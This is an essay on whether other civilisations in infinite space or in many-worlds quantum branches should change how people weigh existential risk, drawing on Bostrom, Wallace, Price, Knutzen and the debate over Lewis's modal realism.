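# Should survival in other branches or distant regions change how we act on existential risk?

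## What it means to survive or die out elsewhere

Several theories in physics imply that the universe contains other civilisations like ours, some identical to ours up to the present, and that their futures differ. If so, some versions of humanity will survive and others will die out, whatever happens on this planet. Philosophers and physicists have asked what this means for people trying to prevent human extinction.

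Suppose a researcher who works on preventing engineered pandemics estimates that her programme lowers the chance of human extinction this century from 2.0% to 1.9%. Then she reads some cosmology and comes to believe that infinitely many civilisations share our history up to this morning. Most of them will survive the century and some will not, whether or not her programme succeeds. Should she work on something else, work less hard, or take different risks with her budget?

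In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, the philosopher Knobe and the physicists Olum and Vilenkin ask nearly the same question about nuclear war and asteroid collisions. They answer that it depends on why we were worried. If we care about particular people and institutions on Earth, learning that there are others elsewhere gives us no reason to care less. But if we feared that extinction would leave the universe without anything like humanity, we were mistaken about the facts.

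An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify, even if everyone survived its arrival. The usual reason for ranking such catastrophes above other disasters comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the number of lives that the resources of space could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds could run on computers. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could plausibly affect lasts years or decades. Such a delay would lose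 only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion.

The argument requires that value adds up across lives, at least in large part, and that a life does not count for much less because it lies in the far future, but it does not require strict utilitarianism. Bostrom granted that the case weakens for someone who thinks extinction is bad only for people who actually live. On that view, extinction might take some 40 years of life from each person alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. In a footnote, he also set aside the possibility that our actions have consequences for infinitely many people, and the calculation does not allow for other humanities with fates of their own.

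### Regions of infinite space

The simplest kind of elsewhere is a very distant part of ordinary space. Light has had about 14 billion years to reach us, and the most distant things we can see are now about 4 × 10²⁶ metres away (Tegmark 2003, *Parallel Universes*). Here, "region" means a part of space of about that size with its own history. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, there are infinitely many regions.

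That alone does not produce duplicates, meaning people or civilisations exactly or nearly like ones here up to some moment. An endless street could have no two houses alike if there were endless ways to build a house. So the argument depends on whether the number of ways a region can be is finite. *Many worlds in one*, a 2001 paper by the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin, argued that it is.

Garriga and Vilenkin define a history by dividing a region into small cells and its past into short steps, then recording roughly how much energy, charge and so on each cell contains at each step, sorting the values into bins. In classical physics the cells and bins could be as small as one liked, so there would be no limit to the number of possible records. In quantum mechanics, when two records differ by too little, the possibilities they describe interfere with each other, as overlapping waves do,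 and it makes no sense to say that one happened and the other did not. There is therefore a finest set of records that are genuine alternatives. That set is finite because a region has a finite volume, a finite age and (with some care over gravity) a finite range of energies. For the smallest cells that physics might allow, Garriga and Vilenkin put the natural logarithm of the number of histories at up to about 10²⁴⁴. For cells the size of an atom, the logarithm is below 10¹⁵⁰.

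The regions develop independently, and every history that the conservation laws permit has a probability above zero. Since there are infinitely many regions but only finitely many possible histories, with probability one every permitted history occurs in infinitely many regions. Garriga and Vilenkin give the example of regions where Al Gore is President and Elvis is still alive. Infinitely many regions also share our history up to the present, and the next century goes well in infinitely many of these and badly in infinitely many others.

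Tegmark estimated how far away the duplicates are by first calculating that about 10¹¹⁵ protons would fit into a region at a temperature below 10⁸ degrees. If each slot can be full or empty, there are 2 to the power 10¹¹⁵ arrangements, and one would expect to pass about that many regions before finding a repeat. The distance in region-widths is the cube root of that number, but cube roots and units make no visible difference to numbers of this size, so the distance is about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁵ metres. The same reasoning puts the nearest duplicate of a single person at 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres, and the nearest duplicate of everything within 100 light years at 10 to the power 10⁹¹ metres. Tegmark thinks the nearest copy of a person is probably much closer, because planets form and life evolves by the same processes everywhere. Still, the estimate for a person has about 10²⁹ digits when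 written out in metres, compared with 27 digits for the distance to the edge of what we can see.

Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof", and Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, dispute that the number of distinct histories is finite. They argue that gravity lets energy density grow without limit inside black holes and at the big bang, and since every history passed through the big bang, the number of distinct histories may be infinite. They add that the number of bins may keep growing as space expands. Neither objection seems fatal. Garriga and Vilenkin begin their histories some 400,000 years after the big bang, when light could first travel freely and matter was nearly uniform, and they put all extreme densities into one bin because no observer could tell them apart. A count that grows with time is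 still finite at any given time, which is enough for a duplicate of our history up to the present. The ethical question also does not depend on exact copies. Any universe or multiverse large enough to contain other civilisations like ours with different fates is a big world, and civilisations merely like ours must be far more common than identical ones.

The philosopher Mark Satta raises a more relevant objection in *Evil Twins and the Multiverse*. He accepts that the duplicates are plausible but doubts that their lives differ in every way we can imagine. A tiger that picks the lock of its cage, buys timber and builds a houseboat is conceivable and breaks no known law of quantum mechanics, but what we know of animals makes it doubtful that any region contains one. Similarly, your duplicates might choose exactly as you do in every region. On Garriga and Vilenkin's reasoning, even the tiger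 has a probability above zero, but then such tigers are too rare to matter, and the useful question is how common each outcome is. For extinction, this is the share of survivors, the fraction of duplicates of our civilisation that avoid catastrophe. If practically any civilisation with our history succumbs to some danger, that share is close to zero, however large space may be.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca correctly note that the argument assumes space is infinite. Cosmologists investigate this by measuring the curvature of space. A closed space, curved like the surface of a ball, is finite, while a flat or open one is infinite in its simplest form. Measurements show that space is close to flat. Data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, once pointed to a closed space, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), a review, finds newer results broadly compatible with flatness.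 According to *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026), recent data mildly favour an open space, though how much depends on what one assumes about the history of cosmic expansion.

Even a perfectly flat space could be finite, since *Limited Impact of CMB B-mode Polarization on Constraints on Cosmic Topology* (2026) explains that curvature does not fix the overall shape of space. A flat space can join up with itself, like the screen of an old arcade game where a ship leaves on the right and comes back on the left. *It's All Ok* (2025) converts one hint of negative curvature into a curvature radius of about 21 Hubble lengths, or very roughly 3 × 10²⁷ metres. That is a few times the distance we can see, but far less than 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres. Infinite space is the simplest model that fits the data, but nobody has measured whether space is infinite.

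### Island universes

The theory of inflation gives a reason to expect infinite space. In this theory, the big bang followed a period of extremely fast expansion driven by false vacuum, an unstable state with high energy and repulsive gravity. Where false vacuum decays, ordinary matter appears, and that moment is the big bang for anyone who later lives there. The decay happens at random, earlier in some places than in others. In nearly all models, the remaining false vacuum expands faster than it decays, so inflation stops in some places but never everywhere, which is why it is called eternal inflation. The regions where it has stopped are island universes, surrounded by space that is still inflating.

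Each island is infinite on the inside, even if the universe as a whole is finite at any one time. Knobe and colleagues explain how both can be true by distinguishing two ways of keeping time. Seen from the inflating sea, an island grows at its edge for ever. People inside count time from their own big bang, and for them all of that growth belongs to the same early moment, so the island is infinite in space. Nobody can travel from one island to another, but a single island has room for all the duplicates that the recurrence argument needs.

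Proportions are hard to define when there are infinitely many cases. Within an island, Knobe and colleagues propose counting the cases inside a sphere and finding the value that the ratio approaches as the sphere grows. That value is the quantum-mechanical probability, so if a civilisation at our stage has a 98% quantum chance of surviving the century, 98% of our duplicates will survive it. There is no equally natural method for counting across islands. The philosopher of science John Norton explains this difficulty, known as the measure problem, in *Eternal Inflation* (2018). There are infinitely many universes like ours and infinitely many unlike it, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. He borrows an illustration from Alan Guth, who first proposed inflation. If the whole numbers are written in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even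 one, every number appears exactly once, yet about two thirds of any long stretch from the start are odd. The proportion depends on the order, and no order has been shown to be the right one for island universes.

Some cosmologists, including Paul Steinhardt, treat this as a reason to doubt eternal inflation. If everything happens infinitely often and there are no proportions, it is hard to see what observation could count for or against the theory. The problem affects the pandemic researcher's reasoning less. Norton remarks that in an endless array of fair coins, the number of coins does not alter the chance that ours shows heads. Likewise, the researcher's estimate for our own civilisation is unchanged, but without further assumptions she cannot say what fraction of all civilisations, in all islands, survive.

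### Quantum branches

The other kind of elsewhere is a quantum branch, which need not be far away in space. Quantum mechanics describes an atom that may decay within the hour by a state with two parts, one for decay and one for no decay, each with a number called its amplitude. As long as nothing disturbs the atom, the two parts can interfere. Once a detector clicks, or fails to click, the difference between them spreads into the detector, the air, the light leaving the room and the person listening. After that, nobody could in practice bring the two parts together again, and each develops as though the other were absent. This process, called decoherence, is the same loss of interference that makes Garriga and Vilenkin's histories count as separate alternatives.

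Experiments have confirmed decoherence, but physicists disagree about what happens to the part of the quantum state that we do not see. In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, that part still exists. The quantum state never collapses to a single outcome but divides into histories that do not interact, called branches. The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, which measures how much of the quantum state it makes up, not the number of branches. If the amplitude for decay is 0.6 and the amplitude for no decay is 0.8, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to one. Other physicists would describe a weight of 0.36 as a 36% chance. Whether many-worlds theorists can also treat it as a chance is disputed, because in their view both outcomes occur.

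*What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey by the journal *Nature*, which contacted more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses. Many worlds, the interpretation that includes other branches, was the favourite of 15%. The Copenhagen interpretation, a practical approach that leaves the nature of measurement vague, had 36%, and Bohmian mechanics, in which particles follow definite paths guided by a wave, had 7%. Scientific American's version of the feature, *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, gives 17% for approaches that treat quantum states purely as information and about 4% for theories of spontaneous collapse. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, as opposed to adequate or useful. The respondents may not be typical, and a vote can't settle which interpretation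 is right. Experiments haven't settled it either, because the interpretations broadly predict the same results. Many worlds is a minority view, but it has serious defenders, and someone who gave it no credence would be more confident than the field is.

Infinite space and quantum branches are separate hypotheses, so a person who rejects one still has to consider the other. Garriga and Vilenkin stress that their picture of infinite space holds under any interpretation of quantum mechanics. If many worlds is also true, there are many eternally inflating universes, each with infinitely many regions. They call the distant regions "unquestionably real", in contrast to the branches, but that claim is only as strong as the case for infinite space.

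### What our actions can reach

We cannot influence distant regions. Tegmark notes that if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the space between us and other regions will stretch faster than light can cross it, so they will stay separate from ours forever. Knobe and colleagues allow that this limit on travel would disappear if dark energy, which causes the acceleration, faded away. At distances like those above, that possibility makes no difference to decisions made this century.

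We also cannot affect branches that split off in the past. Suppose that a quantum event in October 1962, amplified through the weather or an officer's nerves, determined whether the Cuban missile crisis ended in nuclear war. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is then a branch in which the war happened. Nothing we do will change that branch's weight or who, if anyone, survived in it.

Branches that will descend from the present do depend on what we now do, because our present is their past. Give all of them together a weight of 1. Without the researcher's programme, let the branches in which humanity survives the century have a total weight of 0.980, and with it 0.981. Her work moves a weight of 0.001 from extinction to survival. (This reads her 2% as a fact about branches. Some of it may be plain ignorance, for instance about how lethal a pathogen can become, and the answer to that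 is the same in every branch.)

A duplicate civilisation in a distant region has its own researcher with her own programme, and nothing in our laboratory causes anything in hers. It can still look like one of these descendants, because it too matches us until now and may differ later.

So the pandemic researcher can still make a difference to our own region and to the branches that come after us, but her priorities, her motivation and her attitude to risk might change. Bostrom ranked extinction by comparing the loss of everything with the loss of a little, and if humanity goes on elsewhere, she may wonder whether extinction here is still the loss of everything. Even if she keeps her ranking, she might lose motivation. Garriga and Vilenkin considered sending messages into new universes so that some of our legacy would outlast us, but decided that it was "rather pointless" because infinitely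 many such messages arrive anyway. As for risk, suppose she must choose between a programme sure to save half of the coming branches, by weight, and one with an even chance of saving all of them or none. Both give humanity a one-in-two chance if only one history is real, but if all the branches are real, only the first guarantees that some of them survive.

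## The view that nothing changes

On the simplest view, the pandemic researcher should act exactly as she would in a single world. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* lists the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace among those who think that a person in many worlds is in much the same position as an observer in one universe that develops by chance.

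Suppose a project lowers the chance of existential catastrophe from 20% to 19%. Let a future without a catastrophe be worth V and a future with one be worth nothing. In a single world, the project raises the expected value of the future (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) from 0.80V to 0.81V. Now suppose that many worlds is true and that the percentages describe branches. The branches that avoid catastrophe have a total weight of 0.80 without the project and 0.81 with it, so the sum of each branch's value multiplied by its weight also rises from 0.80V to 0.81V. A rival project with the same cost might leave the risk at 20% but make every surviving future 1% better, which would give 0.80 × 1.01V, or 0.808V. This is 0.002V less than the first project gives, whether there is one world or many. Both calculations always multiply and add the same numbers, so they rank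 options the same way.

Like the researcher's 2%, the 20% may partly or wholly reflect shared uncertainty, which is ignorance about a fact that is the same in every branch. In the extreme case, either every branch survives or none does. We then do not know whether the share of branches that survive is 1 or 0, but its expected value is still 0.80.

Distant regions make even less difference on an additive view, where the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the lives or regions in it. If the background population (all the beings elsewhere whose lives our choices do not affect) has a total value of B, the project raises the sum from B + 0.80V to B + 0.81V. As long as B is finite, the project adds 0.01V whatever B is.

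For branches, the view depends entirely on multiplying the value of each branch by its weight. That step needs a defence, because people in a branch of weight 0.001 are as real as those in any other.

### Weights in place of probabilities

Carroll's defence starts with what would happen if we ignored the weights. If a utilitarian added up the happiness in every branch and counted each branch in full, every measurement with two outcomes would double the happiness in the universe. The best way to do good would then be to keep measuring the spins of atoms, even though this would make nobody's life better. Carroll concludes that a sensible utilitarian has to count the happiness in a branch in proportion to the branch's thickness, or weight. The total then stays the same when a branch of weight 0.5 divides into two of weight 0.25.

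This shows that ignoring the weights has absurd consequences, but some other way of discounting might avoid them too. The Deutsch-Wallace theorem is meant to rule out the other ways. The physicist David Deutsch published the first version in 1999, and Wallace reworked it several times between 2003 and 2012. According to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), Wallace replaced Deutsch's assumptions with weaker but more numerous ones. Wallace has a stake in the result, since he argues in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) that quantum mechanics as physicists now use it "pretty much just is" the many-worlds theory. He admits that this claim is controversial.

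The theorem is about choice. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2004) puts it in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, the genuine problems about probability in many worlds come down to how a rational person should act when a measurement is about to happen. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, imagines someone who believes in many worlds, knows the weights, and has to choose between bets that bring different rewards in different branches. He assumes that she has plenty of options. She can arrange for any reward, divide a branch in any proportions, and erase the record of a measurement after the reward arrives. He then lays down some rules for her preferences, which in plain words are roughly these:

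- Her preferences form a consistent ranking. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- She does not plan against her future selves. If her successor in each branch would prefer one way of going on to another, she prefers it now.
- Splitting does not matter to her in itself. If a measurement leaves all the rewards as they were, she does not mind whether it happens.
- She values bets by the physical state they produce. If two bets leave her branch in the same state, she is indifferent between them, however anyone describes them.
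- Microscopic details that make no difference on a larger scale do not matter to her, and a small enough change to a bet never reverses a preference.

Wallace proves from these assumptions that the agent must act as though she were maximising expected utility, with the branch weights as probabilities. Physicists call this assignment of probabilities the Born rule.

The core of the proof begins with two bets on a measurement whose outcomes, "up" and "down", have equal weight. One bet pays on up and the other on down. If the agent erases the record of the result after the payment, both bets leave the same state, a branch with the reward and an equal branch without it, so she must be indifferent between them. The erasure makes no difference to her, so she must also be indifferent without it. Another bet might pay in a branch of weight 2/3 and pay nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. Her successor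 in the paying branch could make a further measurement that divides it into two branches of weight 1/3. She doesn't mind the extra splitting, so the bet is worth as much to her as one that pays in two out of three equal branches.

The same steps apply to the project. We can divide the coming branches into a hundred slices of weight 0.01 each. Humanity avoids catastrophe in 80 of them without the project and in 81 with it.

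Wallace compares rewards of different sizes in the standard way, by assigning the best reward a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting a middling reward in every branch and getting the best reward in branches of total weight 0.7 and the worst in the rest. The middling reward then has a utility of 0.7. Her utilities therefore come from her own preferences, while the proof determines how she must treat the weights.

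Wallace's argument relies heavily on the rule about future selves, which he defends with an example from the philosopher David Albert. Albert proposed, as a joke, that people should care more about the branches where they are fatter, because there is more of them there. Someone who did this would want her successors in lucky branches to gain weight and those in unlucky branches to diet. Her successors would not care, so she might hire minders to enforce the diets. Because branching happens all the time, she would be at odds with nearly all her future selves and could not carry out any plan.

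In branches where humanity is extinct, there are no successors to have preferences, but this gap is probably small. Huw Price, a philosopher and critic of the theorem, points out in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that decision theory concerns what a person cares about when she chooses, whether or not she lives to see it. People on their deathbeds, for example, can still choose between futures.

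Not all physicists and philosophers accept the proof. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) identifies problems in it and suggests corrections. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) still lists probability as a notable challenge for many worlds. But the view that nothing changes can be held without a proof. Ordinary decision theory does not prove that we should follow known chances either. As Wallace notes, someone who gives a 99% probability to heads on an apparently fair coin breaks no rule of decision theory. Papineau argued in 1996 that many-worlds theorists may simply assume that weights guide action, with as much justification as everyone else has for following chances.

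### Why counting branches fails

Wallace argues that we cannot treat every branch equally instead of weighting them, because there is no such thing as the number of branches. Decoherence separates histories gradually, and how many we find depends on how finely we distinguish them, just as the number of hills in a landscape depends on what we call a hill. We can say that humanity survives in some branches and dies out in others, and we can say how much weight each group has, but "most branches" has no meaning apart from weight.

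Suppose we agreed on a count anyway. In Wallace's example, a measurement has two outcomes, and a reward worth r follows one of them. A person who gives every branch equal weight values this at r/2. If her successor in the rewarded branch then makes another two-way measurement, two of the three resulting branches contain the reward, so she values the same arrangement at 2r/3, and the extra r/6 comes only from the additional split.

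Counting branches gives absurd results when applied to extinction. Suppose humanity survives in one branch and goes extinct in another of equal weight. The survivors then make ten two-way measurements in a row, and for simplicity nothing else splits. There are now 1,024 branches with survivors and one without, so humanity survives in 99.9% of branches, although those branches still have only 50% of the total weight. Someone who counted branches would therefore fund spin measurements instead of pandemic prevention.

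### Extreme caution and growing stakes

Magnus Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, discusses two more ways the theory might seem to change everything. One is the philosopher David Pearce's argument that we should act with extraordinary caution. He argues that even a careful driver injures people in some thin set of branches, so we should drive ultracautiously to keep such branches as few as possible.

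Vinding thinks Pearce has the wrong aim. Any way of living, even an excessively cautious one, injures someone in some branch. Suppose a laboratory could remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal leak by delaying a vaccine, but the delay would add a 1 in 1,000 risk of a pandemic that kills many more people. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible across all branches would not delay, and neither would someone who believes in a single world. Vinding also observes that a very large ordinary universe contains drivers just like us who hit pedestrians. Anyone who already believes in such a universe and drives normally has no new reason to slow down.

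Wallace also thinks many worlds mostly does not change what we should do, Wiblin and Harris (2021) report in *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*. He discusses people who drive home drunk and arrive safely. There are branches where the driver killed someone, but a person who had thought clearly about small chances of terrible outcomes should already have been very worried.

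The other supposed implication Vinding discusses is that the stakes rise exponentially over time. The physicist Bryce DeWitt described the theory as one where 10¹⁰⁰ slightly imperfect copies of a person are constantly splitting into further copies. If the number of sentient beings really multiplied like that every second, the last second before life ended would matter more than all of earlier history. We should then care far more about the very end of the future than about anything we could do this century.

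Vinding's answer, which he takes from Tegmark, is that a universe like ours has a finite number of possible states, and time moves us from one to another without adding any. He suggests picturing an intertwined rope instead of a branching tree. Some physicists go further and identify the quantum branches with the distant regions of an inflating universe. On that view, our copies always existed, and "branching" means that some of them stop resembling us.

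That identification is speculative, but the reply does not need it. The weights alone solve the problem, because the total weight of all branches descending from the present stays the same over time. Vinding also warns that his conclusion comes from a brain that "very much wants to preserve common sense".

If the total weight stays constant while the branches divide, each person's share shrinks. After ten even two-way splits, each of the researcher's successors has 1/1,024 of her original weight. She may feel that her work matters about a thousand times less than it did.

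The good she can do does shrink by a factor of 1,024 if we measure it against everything that descended from her starting point. But the same factor applies to the good she could do instead and to what she gives up. Suppose that one project would do 10 units of good in the branches that follow from hers, another would do 6, and each would require her to give up 2. The net benefits are 8 and 4. Dividing both by 1,024 leaves the first project twice as good as the second, and both still better than doing nothing. Wallace's definition of probability already includes this kind of division. For a person in a branch of weight w₀, the probability of an event is the weight of the later branches where it happens, divided by w₀.

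The shrinking weights give her no reason to hurry, either. If she leaves the work until tomorrow, she will have many successors, each with a small weight. All of them can do the work, and their weights add up to hers today.

### Caring how outcomes are distributed

Price asks why weight should matter at all. He begins by imagining that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it in place of the missing one. The operation carries small risks that seem reasonable to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less willing to go ahead, and learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight makes no difference to him.

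In a single world, we neglect the unlikely victim of an operation because the low probability means we are confident that he will never exist. In many worlds he certainly exists, and a low weight does not make his pain less real. Greaves suggests that weight measures how much a rational person should care about a branch, because there is, in a sense, less of a low-weight successor. Price does not see why our concern for someone's welfare should depend on how much of him there is, and neither Greaves's suggestion nor the theorem really explains why it should. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) treats weight as objective probability but still expresses doubt that many worlds is free of "moral conundrums". It mentions a patient whose treatment involves quantum processes with several outcomes, all of which will happen.

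If all the outcomes are real, choosing between bets means choosing how good and bad lives are distributed, and people often care about a distribution as well as its sum. Price imagines leaving $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. The second will leaves no child worse off, but many of us would think it worse because it is unfair. In Price's view, rationality concerns how we pursue what we care about, and it doesn't require us to care only about a weighted sum.

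Carroll briefly felt the force of this in a conversation with the philosopher Lara Buchak, which *Inequality Penalty* reproduces. Buchak asked him to imagine a hundred possible future Seans. He could give each of them $1 million, or he could give $1 million to 98 of them, nothing to one and $20 million to the other. The second plan gives more on average, $1.18 million. Buchak holds that he may still reasonably prefer the first, because only one of the Seans will be actual and it is up to him how much weight to give the worst off. Carroll realised that if a quantum device made the selection, all of them would be actual on his own theory, and said that this might be a life-changing moment. He had always maintained that many worlds makes no difference to ethics, and he later returned to that position. He said that none of his successors could complain, because he had made the choice himself,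 and that the analysis is the same as for a 1% chance in a single world.

That answer suits a bet with one's own money. Greaves has proposed a similar distinction, that branching differs from ordinary questions of fairness because everyone affected is a future version of the person who chooses. Price rejects it even for private decisions, since people can care about anyone in any branch. It is of little use for existential risk, where nearly all the people affected are other people. (That is equally true of a gamble with humanity's future in a single world, of course, and many people object to those too.)

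To illustrate the objection, suppose that under a cautious policy every branch avoids catastrophe but reaches a future worth only 0.80V. Under an ambitious policy, branches with a total weight of 0.81 reach a future worth V, and the rest end in catastrophe and are worth nothing. The ambitious policy has the higher expected value, 0.81V compared with 0.80V. But a person who thinks of the doomed branches as real populations, sacrificed for a slightly higher average, may prefer the cautious policy.

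Wallace replies that his theorem allows this preference. Someone who holds it can give catastrophe a lower utility. If a branch that ends in catastrophe counts as −0.1V instead of zero, the ambitious policy is worth 0.81V − 0.019V, or 0.791V, which is less than the cautious policy is worth. Wallace says he isn't inclined to change his own utilities this way, and invites the reader to call him callous.

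He rejects only the extreme position that no benefit could justify any suffering, however slight the suffering or small the weight of its branch. Under that position, a preference would flip as soon as the weight of the suffering rose above zero, and no physical agent can control outcomes so precisely. He concedes that the theorem could probably accommodate even this position if we allowed infinite utilities.

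This reply protects the theorem, but it gives up part of the view that nothing changes. The theorem leaves people free to choose their utilities. Wallace accepted in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that learning about other branches might make someone much more risk-averse, although it had not made him so. Someone who changes her utilities for this reason will act differently because of many worlds.

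Some preferences also don't fit this treatment. The researcher may have to choose between surely saving half of the branches, by weight, and an even chance of saving all or none. If each branch has a utility that depends only on what happens inside it, the two options must have the same expected utility. But someone who wants at least one branch to survive will prefer the first. Wallace answers a milder case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a student prefers physics to history but likes the idea of studying one in each branch. Wallace says that studying history because a quantum process selected it can count as a different reward from studying history in other circumstances. Likewise, extinction here while other branches survive could count as a different outcome from extinction everywhere. The mathematics then works, but only because what happens in other branches has become part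 of what the researcher values.

So Price is right that rationality alone does not compel everyone to act as they would in a single world, but his objection is a much weaker case for giving up weights. He suggests that we might treat every outcome that occurs as having the same kind of claim on us, whatever its weight. This avoids the problem of counting branches, but it also implies that reducing a risk is worthless unless we can eliminate it. The project would achieve nothing by lowering the weight of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.19, because catastrophe and survival would both still occur in some branches. Price admits that his alternatives fall well short of a complete policy for making decisions.

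The view that nothing changes therefore holds for anyone who values each branch by what happens in it, adds up those values by weight, and does not revise them on learning that the other branches are real. Revising them in the way Wallace allows would change some choices between safe and ambitious policies, but it would not weaken the case for the researcher's work. If each doomed branch counts as −0.1V rather than zero, lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.011V instead of 0.01V.

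## The view that no act changes the whole

On an additive view, the researcher's project adds 0.01V to the value of the universe as long as B, the value of the background population, is finite. If space is infinite, B probably isn't finite, because there would be infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones elsewhere. B + 0.81V would then be no greater than B + 0.80V. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) describes the result as paralysis. We can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which makes no difference to an infinite amount, so it appears that we cannot change the value of the world.

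The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen argues in *Every History* that infinite space raises a separate problem, which would remain even if someone fixed the arithmetic. The problem he describes is that everything that could happen does happen somewhere, whatever we choose.

### Knutzen's argument

Knutzen's first premise is that the universe contains every finite history that the laws of physics allow. He takes this from the recurrence argument for infinite space, but he doesn't need every possible history to occur. If only 95% of them did, we would be just as unable to alter which ones. He does need duplicates who match us up to a choice and then choose differently. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, but in some other region his duplicate held back and the First World War never began. The premise covers only options that the person might actually choose, since there are things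 Princip would not have done in any region. Satta suggested that our duplicates might all choose as we do, but this would require something to keep similar histories from diverging at the moment of choice. Knutzen sees no reason to believe in such a mechanism.

The second premise is that nothing we do affects which histories are actual. Suppose Ayumi needs help and you give it. If you had refused, she would now be worse off, so you have made a local difference. But only some of your duplicates help their Ayumis, say two thirds. Knutzen argues that your choice does not explain that proportion, because the laws of physics determine how often each kind of event occurs.

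Suppose a sphere around us holds 3,000 of your duplicates, of whom 2,000 help. If one more helps, the proportion rises by a thirtieth of a percentage point. In a sphere with three million duplicates, it rises by one thirty-thousandth of a point. As the sphere keeps growing, the proportion approaches a value that one more helper does not change. Knutzen concludes that you make no global difference, meaning that the world's "evaluative profile" (everything that bears on how good or bad it is) stays the same whatever you do.

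Knutzen argues that our lives are therefore globally insignificant. He relies on the philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the value there. On this account, we make no difference to the value of the whole cosmos, though we still matter as much as we ever thought within our own history. Knutzen does not think this makes life meaningless, because worthwhile projects and relationships are still worthwhile.

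It also follows that moral principles of promoting value need a restriction, since nobody can improve an infinite universe. The restricted version is "Promote value around here!" This restriction makes almost no difference for existential risk, because Knutzen allows "here" to include everything we could affect under the known laws of physics, and that covers all the stars in Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste.

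His main target is impersonal consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, judged from a standpoint that favors no place over another. He asks why, from that standpoint, it should matter whether we inhabit a history where Ayumi gets help, since histories of both kinds exist anyway. He calls our choices "self-locating rather than world-determining".

Knutzen raises the same question about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mostly on the long-term consequences of our actions. In some regions humanity lasts for billions of years and fills its surroundings with life, in others it died out in the late Pleistocene, and in many more it ends at some point in between. Someone who takes the standpoint of the whole universe seems to have no special reason to care whether our own history ends in the 22nd century or the 567th.

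Knutzen rejects the nihilist conclusion that nothing we do matters, because he finds it much more likely that some step in the argument is wrong than that we have no reason to help people in need. He regards nihilism as a last resort and thinks other moral theories make good sense of our reasons. Johann Frick, for instance, holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that preserving it is the fitting response, even if doing so does not make the world better. Samuel Scheffler adds that we love humanity and that our own projects and traditions depend on its future. These are reasons to preserve the humanity we belong to, and events in distant regions don't weaken them.

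So the pandemic researcher should carry on, but her priorities could depend on which of these answers she accepts. If she remains a consequentialist and adds "around here", she can keep Bostrom's whole calculation. If she follows Frick or Scheffler, her reasons to preserve humanity need not grow in proportion to the number of future people, so it is less clear that a small reduction in the risk outranks a large benefit today. Knutzen leaves open the possibility that impersonal consequentialism survives his challenge and is the best theory.

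### Adams, Lewis and Heller

The worry predates the cosmology now used to support it. The philosopher David Lewis defended modal realism, the thesis that every way a world could be is a way some world is. On this view, the other worlds are as real as ours but causally isolated from it. In *Theories of Actuality* (1974), Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing about an evil, given that it will occur in some other world if it doesn't occur in this one. He doubted that someone who held a view like Lewis's could give a satisfying answer.

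Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that this is a problem only for utilitarians "of an especially pure sort", who want to maximise the total good regardless of who gets it or where. Everyone else may care particularly about the people of their own world. Mark Heller revived the objection in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003). He wrote that whatever he does, someone will suffer every ill that a person could suffer, so he seems to have no reason to do good rather than bad. It would then sometimes be permissible to let a child drown when he could easily save her. Since it never is, Heller concluded that modal realism is false.

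Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that saving a drowning child makes a difference even if Lewis is right. Suppose one child is drowning in this world and another in a world where your counterpart, the person there who most resembles you, faces the same choice. You have no causal influence on your counterpart, so saving your child means that one more child lives, whether she saves hers (two instead of one) or doesn't (one instead of none). Heller's answer is that your counterpart will inevitably do the opposite of what you do, so the total is always one, and that it does not matter whether you cause this. The disagreement is therefore partly about decision theory.

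Miller cites the dispute as a case where speculative metaphysics, with little if any scientific evidence, would affect what we ought to do. There is better evidence for infinite space, but infinite space supports a weaker form of Heller's argument. Lewis's worlds include every possibility by definition, so a good deed in one place seems to require a matching omission somewhere else. But the regions of an infinite universe develop independently, so helping Ayumi doesn't cause any duplicate of you to refuse.

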